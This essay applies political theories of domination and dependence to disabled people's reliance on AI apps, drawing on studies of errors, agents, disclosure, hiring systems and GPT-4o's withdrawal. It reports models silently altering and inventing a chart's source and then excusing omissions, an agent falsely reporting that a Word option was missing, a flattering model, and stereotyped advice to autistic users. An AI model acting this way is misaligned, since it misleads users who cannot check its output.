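The 80 is also how much better off she is with the app than she would be if she left it. If the developers improved the app until it was worth 150 to her, the company could take 130, but she would still be better off than before unless it actually took more than 50. A high figure is therefore not in itself a reason to complain. It measures how much she would want something to restrain the company.

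Other customers may provide some of that protection. A company that offers everyone the same terms can't worsen them by 80 without losing the man with the magnifier, and if there are enough people like him, it may leave the terms alone. This protection disappears once the company can tell the two users apart and treat them differently.

There is also a limit to what the company can get from her dependence. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (2009) applies bargaining theory to trade between states and finds that the less dependent state can't automatically turn its advantage into political influence. The same should be true of the app. If the company has already raised the price by 80, it has no bargaining power left to make her sit through loan offers as well. But this assumes that she notices the loan offers. If the app quietly reads one lender's letters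 first and leaves out a rival's, she won't see that the service has got worse, so the threat of her leaving won't stop the company from doing this.

Emerson thought that unequal relations tend to shift, in any of four ways. The weaker party can care less about the goal or find alternatives. The stronger party can come to value the relationship more, often because the weaker one gives it status. Or the weaker parties can combine so that the stronger one has nobody else to turn to, which is how he understood trade unions. Telling people to rely less on AI is mostly advice to care less, a response Emerson connected with the lowered aspirations of oppressed groups. Caring less does reduce the company's power, but for the blind woman it would also mean giving up on reading her post.

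### Power that nothing checks

The figure of 80 measures how far the company could go, but not whether anyone could stop it. The most useful idea for judging that is domination, which the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has developed from Roman republican thought since the 1990s. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) holds that one agent dominates another's choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it. An app company could do all of these to the blind woman: it could have the app skip a letter, charge extra for bank statements, or read an advertisement as though it were advice.

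Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets her say what she likes. She speaks freely only because he permits it, so he dominates her even if he never objects. Pettit calls the opposite condition "independency" because "independence" suggests self-sufficiency, which he isn't defending.

On this view, organisations can dominate people because they make decisions and carry them out. Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks the deeper complaint is about being another person's inferior, and that it makes no sense to rank a person below a company. But Kolodny accepts that subjection to an alien power may also be objectionable, so his criticism does not rule out a user's complaint against a company.

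Pettit also distinguishes power that someone has now from power that someone might gain. A company that can change the woman's app tonight has power over her. The chance that some investor will one day buy every reading app is a risk, which she should worry about in proportion to how likely it is. Without this distinction, everybody would count as dominated all the time, because any group of strangers might unite against anyone.

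In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, the political theorist Frank Lovett argues that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a relationship, someone else in it has power over them, and that power is arbitrary. O'Shea's *Civic Republican Disability Justice* shows how disability, or other people's response to it, can increase each of these three separately. A woman with limited mobility in a remote village depends more on the charity volunteers who drive her to see her friends. Relatives may have more power over a man with an intellectual disability because everyone assumes he can't run his own life. Someone who has trouble expressing himself may find it hard to trigger a review of his care, which leaves the officials who arranged it unaccountable.

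O'Shea adds a case that closely resembles AI services. A specialist team gives a chronically ill patient extra treatment, and can withdraw it if she misses appointments or seems difficult. Withdrawing help isn't interference in the ordinary sense, but she will still be careful not to displease the team. Lovett's account covers her case because it includes the power to change the benefits of someone's choices as well as the drawbacks. An account of capture has to include both too, because a provider's power is mostly over whether people get help.

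Lovett and Pettit disagree about when power is arbitrary. Lovett thinks effective, publicly known rules are enough to constrain it. If a privileged group agreed to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them, he thinks its domination would shrink, even though the rules still favoured it. Pettit thinks the people under the power must have some control over it. Suppose a company announces that it may close any account after thirty days' notice, and always keeps to that rule. The notice supports Lovett's view to some extent, because it lets the blind woman plan. But if the company alone wrote the rule, it can also rewrite it alone, which would leave her as exposed as she was before.

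### Supports that work for someone else

Pettit and Lovett describe what a provider could do to a person who expects it. Timms and Spurrett's *Hostile Scaffolding* describes how a tool can work against its user while seeming to help. Cognitive scaffolding is anything outside a person that changes how much thinking a task takes, such as a wall calendar or a jacket hung on the door as a reminder. It is hostile if it changes the task in a way that undermines the interests of the person attempting it and serves someone else's. A calendar so badly printed that people miss appointments isn't hostile, because nobody benefits from the mistakes.

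Their main example is the slot machine. On an early mechanical machine, a player could roughly estimate the odds by watching the reels. In 1984 Inge Telnaes patented a machine in which a random number generator picks the result and the reels only display it. The generator draws from a much larger range of outcomes than the reels show, and most of the extra outcomes are blanks. Telnaes wrote that a machine should be "perceived to present greater chances of payoff" than it has. The method also makes near misses look more common than they are, because many blanks sit next to winning symbols.

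Casinos went on to study individual players. In 2005 Harrah's planned a system to estimate how much each customer could lose before reaching a "pain point" and going home. Just before that point, an employee called a Luck Ambassador would bring the customer a voucher. The best customers hated the interruption, so casinos began sending credits straight to the machine.

Timms and Spurrett specify that the task the casino's scaffolding corrupts is deciding whether to stop. Plenty of people go to casinos for fun and expect to lose some money, but the interests of player and house diverge over when to stop. A good way to examine any helpful tool is to look for the point where the user's interests diverge from the provider's. For the man with ADHD, that point probably comes when his timetable is good enough and he ought to get on with the day. A company that earns more the longer he stays would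 gain from having the chatbot offer him one more improvement.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that scaffolding would often turn hostile. He argued that someone who tampered with the maps in an underground station couldn't know whom he was misleading and would gain nothing by it. Timms and Spurrett accept this about maps, but reply that a casino controls the whole room and knows who is playing, and that social media companies are in much the same position. A company whose chatbot has a record of everything that has worried the man since March is in that position too.

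### Five questions

Put together, these accounts suggest five questions to ask about someone who relies on a provider:

1. **Exit:** could she move to an adequate substitute at a cost she can bear?
2. **Say:** can she, or people who represent users like her, affect the terms before they change?
3. **Ability to check:** can she, or someone acting for her, find out what the system did and whether it was right?
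4. **Remedy:** if the provider breaks its terms or harms her, can anyone make it put things right soon enough to matter?
5. **Interests:** where her interests and the provider's diverge, whose does the design follow?

A provider has captured someone if she has no good way to leave and neither her say in what it does nor any remedy against it is enough to restrain it. As with Goodin's conditions, one strong protection can make up for weakness in the others. Good exits help even people who never use them. O'Shea argues that a guaranteed basic income would ease domination in a marriage or a job without anyone having to leave.

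The ability to check matters because the other protections depend on it. A user can't leave, object or sue over a change she doesn't know about. If she has to act on the output even though she can't check it, her reliance is compelled.

A separate question, about interests, is whether the provider is already using its freedom against the user. Good intentions don't make up for missing safeguards, for reasons given below. But if the provider is acting against her interests, she has grounds for complaint even without capture, just as a casino customer who is free to walk out can still object that the machine misleads him about the odds.

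Being able to leave a provider also helps only if there is a better one to go to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) discusses nineteenth-century labour republicans, who pointed out that a worker with no land or tools could leave any particular boss but had to find another. If every reading app sells its users' data, switching companies won't protect the woman any better, and the same would be true of a society that relied on a few AI companies. The remedy then has to be a rule that binds all of them.

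### The two cases on good terms and bad

Suppose the blind woman's app is the only one that works with her bank, so she depends on it and the company could take 80. Suppose also that the terms are good. The app reads everything, tells her when it isn't sure, and keeps a list of anything it left out. The company must give six months' notice before removing a feature, users' representatives can block changes to what gets read, and an ombudsman can order a repair within days. She is as dependent on the app as anyone could be on software, but the company hasn't captured her.

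Under bad terms, the company starts skipping what it classes as junk, and a lender pays to have its offers read first. The company can change the service without notice, and her complaints get an automatic reply. She opens the app as often as before and may be just as pleased with it, but her reliance has become capture, which already includes some hostile scaffolding.

The third question is especially hard for her because she uses the app for things she can't see. A second app could catch some mistakes, though both apps may well misread the same layout. It would be safer to have a sighted person read one letter in twenty and compare it with the app's reading. She would give up a little of the privacy she gained, but she can choose which letters to share.

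The man with ADHD starts from a stronger position. Under good terms, he can export his lists to a rival product that works nearly as well, so he depends on having a planning tool but not on this particular one. He pays a flat subscription, so the company earns the same whether planning takes him five minutes or an hour. He can see how the chatbot ranks his tasks and change the ranking. Even if the company ignored his complaints, he would have little to fear from it.

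The bad terms come mostly from his employer, who sets his hours by the tool and won't let him stop using it. The software company controls the ranking, so each company can refer his complaints to the other. Warehouse and delivery workers may already be worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes workplaces where algorithms assign the work and cut the hours of people who fall behind, typically with no way to contest it. If the man's employer let him choose his own planner, his position would improve immediately, even if the software stayed the same.

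### Heavy use, attachment, addiction and error

The five questions leave out how much a person uses a service, which is a poor guide to both capture and dependence. A patient who had stopped using the Argus II, for example, could still need the manufacturer's safety data.

Attachment is closer to capture, because it raises what Emerson calls motivational investment. In his example, someone depends on another person for love and respect, and that person could draw them into crime. Similarly, a company whose users are fond of its chatbot can take more from them before they leave. People are also deeply attached to their guide dogs, but without the same risk, because a dog doesn't use that attachment to change the terms of its help.

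Addiction and capture by a provider can each occur without the other. A smoker may have thirty brands to choose from and still be unable to stop. No single tobacco company has captured him, though the industry may have worked against him. Spurrett's *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies* uses the cigarette as an opening example of a technology whose refinements made consuming nicotine more harmful. A wheelchair owner whose only dealer holds the software is captured but not addicted. The smoker probably needs help to stop, while the wheelchair owner needs to be able to keep using the chair safely.

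Some failures are plain errors. If the app reads "15 mg" as "50 mg", the woman could be badly hurt, but nobody gains from the mistake and the fix is better software. Pettit holds that an agent must know about its power over someone to dominate her, so a bug that the company hasn't discovered isn't domination. If the company has known about the bug for a year and left it alone because its blind customers have nowhere else to go, the misreading is still an error, but capture explains why it hasn't been fixed.

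### Kind providers, willing users and essential services

A company that is hard to leave can capture its users even if it means well and does them no wrong. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares a person's options to doors. All of them may be open, but if a doorkeeper can shut any of them when he likes, she goes through only because he lets her. She is therefore exposed to his power, whether or not he has wronged her.

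Critics think character should count for more. The political scientist Ian Shapiro imagines a bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to attack only the black ones. It seems wrong to say that he dominates the white children just as much. Pettit can reply that both the power itself and the likelihood of its use are grounds for concern, and that the black children are far more likely to be attacked. Likewise, among providers with no safeguards, a kind one is much better for its users than a greedy one. But companies get new owners and run out of money, and users can't easily tell which kind they have. A kind company could also bind itself by contract. A small firm might reasonably fear the lawsuits, but a firm that makes only promises it can take back is asking its users for a lot of trust.

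The appeal to consent is harder to dismiss, because others have too often overruled disabled people's choices. The woman did agree to the terms, but her next best option was worth 30, and one of the terms let the company change the others. Consent to a service also doesn't cover everything the provider does within it. For example, a man who goes into a casino for fun has agreed to lose money, but not to play on reels that misrepresent the odds.

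Contentment is also weak evidence. Pettit borrows Isaiah Berlin's argument that if getting what one wants were enough for freedom, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. Emerson noticed that weaker parties often do change their values until the stronger party's demands hurt less, and that this leaves the balance of power unchanged. The man who decided he had never cared for singing may be an example.

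The woman's consent still matters. If a company has captured her, that is a reason to change what the company may do but, as with the poor options that worried Anita Ho, not a reason to take the choice away from her.

The last worry is that any essential service would fail this test. Households can't change their water company, and Marilyn Friedman, criticising Pettit, observed that whoever can treat a wound can also infect it. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination". If the charge of domination applies to everyone, it means little. But although water customers have almost no way to leave, they do well enough on the other questions, because they usually have published prices, independent quality tests and a regulator who can impose fines. O'Shea answers Friedman in a similar way. A nurse will always be physically able to infect a wound, but her power is much less arbitrary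 if someone reviews what she does and victims get redress quickly.

Pettit asks only that people have enough protection to look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. As O'Shea remarks, this is an unfortunate image for people who can't see. A more practical test for the woman would be whether she can complain about the app without worrying that she will lose it.

Safeguards can also do more harm than good. O'Shea imagines an oversight scheme that makes support workers slightly less able to boss people about, but requires so much reporting that they help far less. He doubts that justice requires such a scheme. A free app run by two volunteers might close if it had to appoint an ombudsman, leaving its users with nothing. It would probably be enough for the volunteers to publish the code so that somebody else could keep the app running.

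Some essential services rightly fail the test. Pettit counts it as interference when a pharmacist refuses to sell medicine in an emergency, or multiplies the price because the customer is desperate. If hers is the only pharmacy for fifty miles and no law limits her prices, her customers are in her power even in the years when she is generous.

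## How disabled people rely on AI, and with what results

Researchers who study disabled people's use of AI can count how often people use a tool and ask whether its mistakes have hurt anyone. Companies' power over these users is harder to document, because a company may go years without using it and surveys seldom cover what a company could do but hasn't done. The evidence on benefits and errors is therefore better than the evidence on providers' power.

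Much of the evidence comes from *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled Americans for the American Foundation for the Blind. All of them used AI, so the survey can't show how many disabled people don't use it. Among the disabled participants, 44% used AI for visual descriptions, compared with 26% of the nondisabled participants. Disabled participants also used AI to make information accessible at work and at school. Almost everyone had learned to use AI on their own, but more disabled than nondisabled participants faced barriers while learning, such as training that required a mouse.

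Continued use is evidence of benefit, since people seldom keep using a tool that doesn't help them. But it doesn't show how much better off they are, which would require comparing their lives before and after they had the tool.

### Mistakes the user can't see

In Hanuschock and Silverman's study, 57% of the 622 participants who used AI description tools rated the descriptions as mostly accurate, and 8% rated them as extremely accurate. But 61 of the 290 blind and low-vision users, or 21%, said that a mistake had hurt them, compared with about 9% of sighted users. One had used AI to help with tax forms and would have filed them with serious errors if a person hadn't checked. Another asked for the directions on a tube of skin medication and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The user caught that mistake because it was absurd, but a plausible one would have been much harder to catch.

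Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that the gap exists because blind users can't look at the original and because some of them use the tools for riskier things, such as medical and financial papers. A simpler explanation is that blind users rely on the tools far more often. About half of them used the tools daily, compared with 9% of sighted users, and daily use gives someone more chances to encounter a bad mistake. The survey can't separate these explanations.

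Disabled users also rated the descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled users did. This may be partly because blind people don't notice the errors, but practice in taking photos and asking questions could produce the same result.

The pattern is similar for AI captions, though the group is much smaller. Of 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing people who used them, 13 (24%) said a mistake had harmed them, compared with 14 of 315 nondisabled users (4%). One caption user saw the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. Even if the 54 were a random sample of deaf and hard-of-hearing users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 37%. The gap with nondisabled users is probably real, but the 24% is not a reliable national estimate.

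### Compelled reliance

In *Playing telephone with generative models*, Elavsky and Bearfield (2025) use the term "compelled reliance" for having to trust output one can't check. They argue that it becomes a problem because the models are mostly right. Suppose an app reads 98 of a woman's 100 letters correctly. If she distrusts it every time, she gives up 98 good readings to avoid two bad ones. Trusting it makes more sense, but then she has no protection against the two bad readings.

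Whether she should trust the app depends on how much harm a misreading could do. She should trust it for junk mail. For a drug label, even one misreading in a hundred may be too many, and she has reason to wait for a person to read it, if anyone is available.

To show how models go wrong, Elavsky and Bearfield used a version of telephone, the game in which players whisper a message down a line. They started with a bar chart Elavsky made in 2017 comparing wage theft by employers with robbery, burglary and other property crimes. They asked a model to describe the chart, asked a fresh chat to draw it from the description, and repeated the two steps. They tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 separately and in combination.

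ChatGPT and Claude both lost or changed details of the original chart. The chart put wage theft at "more than 19", because nobody knows the exact amount. ChatGPT changed this to 19.1 and Claude to 19. The bars grew downwards to suggest loss, which neither model picked up at first. The chart also misprinted its source, the Economic Policy Institute, as "EPF". Both models initially corrected this without mentioning it. When Elavsky and Bearfield later asked for a description for a blind person, both gave the source as the "Economic Policy Foundation", which they had made up. The models also left out much of the chart. When questioned, they said it was best practice to keep alt text short, though nobody had asked for alt text.

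Elavsky and Bearfield present this as a demonstration, not a controlled experiment. It used one chart and two models that were current in 2025, and errors accumulate over the course of the game, whereas a blind reader usually hears a single description. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often today's models make such mistakes. The shortened description is the most worrying part, because a listener can't tell what a description has left out.

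Few people have no choice but to trust the output, though. Taheri, Tazike and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled Americans who used AI assistants or had cut back on them. Five checked important output before acting on it, most often by showing it to a sighted person they trusted. One texts a daughter to ask whether a document looks all right. A blind participant in their sixties or seventies was careful about what they told AI companies, but recognised that this was easier for someone with a sighted spouse, a paid visual interpreting service and decades of practice at managing without AI.

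Whether a person is forced to rely on AI depends partly on how much human help they still have. If a city cut its reading service for blind residents because everyone now has a reading app, the app would be as accurate as before, but residents with no sighted friends would lose their only way to check it.

### Agents that press the buttons

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer's menus and buttons on instruction. It could save a blind person a lot of work, because a screen reader presents controls one at a time and the right one may be three menus down. But an agent can also alter the user's files, a risk beyond that of being misled by an error in a description.

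Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind people such an agent for three weeks, with an interface that worked with their screen readers. The participants used it for their usual tasks and issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, most often Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. The agent, running on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the commands. It partly completed another 34%, getting about two-thirds of the way through on average before it failed. The researchers reran the same commands on four other models, which completed between 38% and 49%.

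The agent did best with simple commands such as changing a font or inserting a page break. It had more trouble when the right control was not visible. When asked to set custom margins in Word, it wrongly reported that the option did not exist, and a user who believed it would have given up. In another case, it completed every step of saving a file as a PDF except pressing Save. Another time, it added a new sheet in Excel and then kept adding more. A sighted user would probably notice the extra sheets immediately, but a blind user would have to look for them.

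These success rates cover only the tasks people were willing to give the agent. Some avoided using it for banking, passwords or personal documents, and some stopped using it for a type of task after the agent had failed at it a few times. Eight people are also too few to represent blind computer users, and none had low vision. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so current models would very likely do better on the same commands.

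The participants' preferences about how an agent should behave may date less quickly. They asked for explanations before it acted and for a chance to approve anything hard to undo. One said, "I do not want it making decisions on its own." Laura Hershey wanted much the same from her attendants. But another participant hoped the agent would explain how an application was organised, so that "I can learn to do it myself the next time". This wish for some self-sufficiency came from the user herself, not from a professional who thought she ought to practise.

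### Telling an assistant about a disability

To get suitable help, people usually have to tell an assistant something about themselves. In Taheri and colleagues' first 12 interviews, six people described giving it instructions instead of a diagnosis. One asks it to leave out asterisks because a screen reader reads them aloud. Another asks for wheelchair-accessible outings but has never named the condition, because it hasn't seemed necessary.

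Many assistants now remember what users have told them, and seven participants welcomed this. Repeating the same facts in every conversation is tiring, especially for people who type slowly. But assistants also brought up stored facts when they weren't relevant. One participant with muscular dystrophy had mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning. The assistant now ends every reminder to drink water by adding that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even in the evening when no caregiver is there, and the participant scrolls past it.

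But five people found that the assistant ignored a physical limit they had told it about. It suggested that the same person with muscular dystrophy get up and take a walk. A writing tool proposed changing "with" to "despite having" in a description of an author with multiple sclerosis, which offended a participant who is proud of being disabled. Most of the others were annoyed rather than hurt.

The interviews also illustrate providers' power. Six participants described the assistant as a discreet helper and told it a great deal, while three thought mainly about the company behind it and told it less. One participant was quickly rejected for an internship at a company that makes one of the assistants they used, and wondered whether anyone there had read their chats. There is no evidence that anyone did, but the participant had no way to find out. The participants were experienced users, and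 several worked with technology for a living, so the study can show what kinds of experiences occur but not how common they are.

*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tests one part of this on a much larger scale, measuring how AI models' advice changes when a user mentions being autistic. The researchers turned 12 stereotypes about autistic people into everyday dilemmas with two options. In one, colleagues are going out for drinks and the user, drained after a long day, asks whether to join them. They first confirmed that the models' advice shifted when a user claimed to have the stereotyped trait, such as being introverted. Then they compared the advice given to users who did and didn't disclose autism, collecting 345,000 responses from six models.

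After users disclosed that they were autistic, the models more often advised them to skip social events, avoid confrontation, stick with what they knew and stay away from romance. Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic people, some of whom found such advice affirming and others infantilising. Either reaction could be right on a particular evening, since a tired person may well be better off at home. But the models had no other information about these users that would explain the change, so their advice was based on a generalisation about autistic people.

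The six models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old, and newer models may behave differently. If they don't, an autistic person who asks for advice every week could end up seeing fewer people without ever getting an answer that looked wrong. Something similar happened to the choir practice of the man with ADHD, though in this case nobody need profit from it. The errors would consistently lean in the same direction, and the user would have trouble noticing because she sees only her own answers.

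### What autistic users gain, and what worries them

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* drew on 3,984 posts by autistic people about using chatbots, written on Reddit, X and Tumblr between January 2023 and September 2025. Many describe practical relief. One person who couldn't start on anything gave ChatGPT their whole task list and asked it to set priorities. Another, overwhelmed at a public swimming pool, typed a few words asking for help and got it. A third, after contacting a colleague three times without getting a useful answer, had the chatbot turn an angry draft into a polite request that the colleague take the lead.

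Translation of that kind also drew the most striking complaint. One user relied on ChatGPT for so many messages that eventually they couldn't send an email without it, and said it "felt like the ultimate masking". The people they wrote to were, in effect, getting to know ChatGPT. A person could reasonably want help with one furious work email and still be dismayed to find themselves using a chatbot for every message, so how many of their messages go through it seems to matter more than whether they use it at all.

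The study also warns that the chatbot can reinforce delusional thinking by agreeing too readily, though the posts it quotes on this are mostly about self-diagnosis. One user was delighted that a questionnaire from ChatGPT had confirmed "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic, while another told people not to use it for exactly this. Nobody checked who was right, so it is hard to tell benefits from errors here. Some autistic users had given up ChatGPT because of its effects on artists and the environment, and accepted the loss of help. The study also raises the concern that users will lose the ability to start tasks on their own, but posts can't show whether that happens, and the relevant trials mostly involve nondisabled people.

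The evidence on ADHD is thinner. It consists largely of testimonies, such as those CHADD collected from its support groups, and small studies of people in particular jobs. These make it plausible that a chatbot helps the man with ADHD plan his day, but none measured whether using one helps someone like him pay more of his bills on time.

People who speak through communication aids are the least studied group. Only 27 took part in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey. About half said their device's voice represented them somewhat or very well, and 22% said it didn't represent them at all. Several wanted faster speech, more natural voices or better prediction of what they were about to say. One wanted Claude to be both a voice and an "intellectual advocate" that would put complex ideas into accessible language.

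Faster prediction would help someone who types with her eyes. But as a device moves from completing words to composing arguments, listeners will find it harder to know how much of the message is hers, which was the problem with facilitated communication. She can judge that herself if she reads what the device proposes and has time to reject it. Captioning is another obstacle. A caption user in the same survey complained that AI captions are "horrible" at transcribing the voices of some communication devices.

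### Does AI replace human help?

Disabled people sometimes want AI to replace help from other people. Autistic users turned to ChatGPT partly to avoid wearing out their friends and relatives, and one wrote that using it meant "I don't overburden the people I love". Others, such as a blind woman who used a reading app, want privacy.

In other situations, disabled people want a person. When Silverman and colleagues asked about a call to technical support that involved giving an account number, 73% of participants preferred a human to a chatbot, and disability made no difference. Among caption users, 67% of disabled people and 60% of nondisabled people thought human captions were better than AI ones. The answers suggest that people prefer AI where a human helper would get tired or learn too much about them, and prefer a person where a mistake would be serious or someone might misuse what they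 say.

These findings are consistent with AI adding to human help, but they are mostly stated preferences. None of the studies measured how much help people got from others before and after they started using AI. They also could not show what happens when someone else makes the choice, such as when a college replaces its human captioners with AI to save money and the deaf student has no say.

### Systems that employers and insurers choose

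Job applicants have even less say over the AI that screens them. In the survey by Silverman and colleagues, 42% of job seekers had taken an automated test or interview. More disabled than nondisabled applicants reported difficulties with it. Some had to turn off their assistive technology, which can leave a blind person unable to read the test. Others thought they were being judged by standards designed for neurotypical people.

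Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, interviewed 17 blind and low-vision people in the summer of 2024 about how they dealt with AI in hiring. Several used other software to get past the hiring systems. One pasted job descriptions into a word-cloud generator to find the most common terms, then used them in the application. Another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for. Tools meant to help sometimes misrepresented them. LinkedIn's bio writer kept adding programming languages one woman didn't know, including Java, to her bio.

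They learned many of these tricks from other blind people, and often found friends more useful than career offices, so those without such friends missed out on this help. One participant refused to use AI at all, hoping to encourage employers to do the same. She worried that a program would reject everyone who said they didn't drive, whereas a human reader might still call her for an interview.

The applicants were reporting what they believed about the filters. The interviewers had no access to employers' systems, so they couldn't tell how often an algorithm had rejected anyone, or why. The applicants' beliefs are plausible, since Imteyaz and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI résumé screeners marked down achievements related to disability. But some applicants were surely blaming AI for decisions a person made.

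The applicants couldn't choose the system, see its criteria or find out why it had rejected them, and they could avoid it only by not applying. Their ignorance is evidence that others have power over them. The employer holds much of this power, and the software vendor holds some. By the test for capture, the applicants lack a workable exit, a say in the system and the ability to check it, though a discrimination law with real penalties could still protect them.

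Evidence about insurers' use of AI is weaker. Disabled participants in the same survey were almost three times as likely as nondisabled ones to report a healthcare denial in the past two years. Silverman and colleagues note that AI increasingly drives such decisions, but patients can rarely tell whether it drove theirs. Disabled people also tend to need more care, so they make more requests that an insurer could deny.

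### What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

The clearest recent case of a provider using its power is OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a model that many people had used daily for over a year. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts the events. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users protested. In September, a manager confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users about two weeks' notice.

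*GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) collected 645 usable responses. Of roughly 360 GPT-4o users with a disability or health condition, 65% called the model a significant or essential accessibility aid. Among the current users in this group, 90% had looked for a replacement, and 95% of those who looked said no other AI model would do. Users with a disability or health condition were also more likely than other users to say they had gone without support at a critical moment because of the switching between models (55% against 35%).

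The survey's sample was bound to produce high figures. Duchesne and Xu recruited people through the #keep4o hashtag, which users had adopted to save the model, and through a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Both disclose that they belong to the movement. One question, which asked autistic users whether GPT-4o served as a "cognitive bridge", offered only two positive answers, both strong. The survey and a follow-up with 110 people ended before the February withdrawal, so respondents could only predict how permanent loss would affect them. The survey is decent evidence that some disabled people depended on GPT-4o, but it can't show how many did or how they fared after the withdrawal.

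Wu's study is larger but isn't about disability. In 22,879 of the 61,846 posts with the hashtag, users gave a reason for keeping the model, and in 28% of those they said there was no equivalent alternative. Rival chatbots were easy to find, but people had spent months learning how to get what they needed from one model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who saw that work undone overnight when OpenAI removed the model without notice. An autistic person who relies on predictable replies may lose more in such a change than someone who only wants a recipe.

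*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, disputes users' complaint that the new models were cold and robotic. It suggests that the protest can be read as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. A user could be grieving and also be right that capability was lost. Attachment doesn't make the loss less real, but it makes users' own ratings a poor measure of how well the replacement works.

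OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). But OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so the total may include many users who couldn't have chosen it. A small share is also weak evidence of how much those who did choose it would lose. Still, the model was known for flattering people, so a company that cared about its users might have retired it anyway.

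Users had some influence, since their protest in August got the model back. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its January announcement that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to other models. But users' influence depended on the company choosing to listen, and nothing obliged it to keep the model or help anyone replace it.

After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, it still offered software developers a version from November 2024, but within days it removed the newer version that was closest to the one in ChatGPT. People with the technical skills to connect to the older version could keep something like the assistant they knew. Setting up that connection would have been hard for someone who had relied on GPT-4o because they find it difficult to start and organise tasks.

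## Whether the argument carries over to AI and to nondisabled users

Nondisabled users complained about losing GPT-4o in much the same way as disabled users did. But the argument against self-sufficiency started with people who couldn't wash themselves or read a letter without help. Applying it to people who could do a task but would rather not requires further justification.

Suppose a trainee accountant with no disability has a chatbot check her clients' books and write most of her emails. If someone tells her she relies on it too much, she might answer, as Brisenden did, that independence means deciding what gets done and doesn't require doing it all herself.

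### What disabled people could teach everyone else

Elaine Short, a disabled computer scientist at Tufts University who works on robots, proposes in *Disability Community Has Long Wrestled with 'Helpful' Technologies* that everyone should think of AI as assistive technology. She argues that nobody is fully independent, but that disabled people need unusual kinds of help, which are easy to see. Because they have had to think harder than most people about how to live with help, and also give plenty of it, they know things that new users of AI have yet to learn.

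Help can take over from the person it is meant to serve. Short gives the example of a parent who cleans your room and hides everything you need. Some wheelchair users have put spikes on the handles of their chairs to stop strangers from pushing them. Short wants AI to act as a partner instead. Her lab works on robot arms, which can move in almost as many ways as a human arm. A joystick only goes back and forth and side to side, so software guesses what the user is trying to do and moves the arm to suit. Short's lab found that people soon noticed this help, tried to understand it and then tried to make it do what they wanted, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that people would ignore it. People can even get a robot that was trained to carry a cup of water to pour the water on their plants.

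These findings suggest that people want to direct the help they get and will make an effort to do so. They are less informative about chatbots, because anyone can see a robot arm going the wrong way, whereas the man with ADHD never noticed his choir practice moving down the list.

*AI and disabled people's independent living* (2025), published in the journal *AI and Society*, makes a more formal version of the case. It uses the social model and the ideas of the independent living movement to sort AI's effects into barriers and enablers. It suggests that as AI spreads, technical help could become ordinary and "illuminate interdependence". If the accountant and all her colleagues openly use a helper, the blind woman's app may no longer look like a sign of weakness. But according to the paper, people would first have to stop overvaluing self-sufficiency and fetishizing technology, and someone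 would have to deal with the injustices that algorithms cause.

The first condition is hard to meet. Fraser and Gordon's history shows that Americans who got help with their mortgages still called other people dependent for drawing welfare. The accountant's firm could likewise call her chatbot a productivity tool and a disabled colleague's chatbot a special accommodation. Evidence from disabled people themselves is also scarce. *Artificial intelligence and independent living*, from the European Network on Independent Living, reports a lack of research. The network's own study in early 2024 drew 16 survey responses and a discussion among 10 people.

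### A helper that needs nothing back

Interdependent people each contribute something, but a chatbot has no needs that the accountant could meet. It also owes her nothing, since nobody can hold a model to a promise. A critic could therefore say that she depends on the chatbot without being interdependent with it, and that praise for interdependence gives her no reason to be pleased about this.

She could reply that her relationship is with the company and the people who work there. Ashley Shew's examples support this view. In a talk described on InterAccess' *Terra Firma* page, Shew discusses the bionic eye alongside a company that shifted away from a product for people on lower incomes, leaving them with unusable cochlear implants and no support for repair or replacement. The company, not the device, had taken on these patients and then abandoned them.

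The reply identifies the right party to the relationship, but that relationship is very lopsided. A company needs its customers as a group. If it has a million subscribers paying $20 a month and the accountant cancels, it loses a millionth of its income, while she may spend weeks reorganising her work. In Emerson's terms, she depends on the company and it hardly depends on her. The company's staff rely on customers for their wages, but an engineer and a subscriber have little influence over each other's terms. Customers get closer to interdependence when they act together, as GPT-4o's users did in August 2025.

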